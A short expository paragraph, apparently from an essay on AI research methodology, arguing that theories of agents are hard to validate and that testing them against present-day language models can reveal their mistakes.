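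It is hard to check whether a theory of agents describes anything people will build. Mathematical ideas often go unused for decades, and most are never used. Even a correct theory can miss what matters about a particular system, for example by assuming that the system always pursues one goal. Testing theories on present models can expose some of these mistakes. A theory meant to cover every learning system should make correct predictions about LLMs, even if AGI will be very different from them.
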